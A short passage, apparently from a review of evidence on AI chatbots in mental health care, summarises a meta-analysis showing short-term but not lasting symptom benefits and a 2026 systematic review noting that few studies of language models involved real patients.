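There is much less evidence about lasting benefit, with or without appraisals. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in symptoms of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so they provide little evidence about longer periods. Effects were larger in trials with personalised and empathetic responses, which fits the idea that understanding the individual helps, but the trials also differed in other ways.

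Studies of recent language models often do not involve patients or users. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026), a systematic review, found ten studies of models that deliver or support treatment. Five used written case descriptions, one used past records, and four collected new data as people used the systems.
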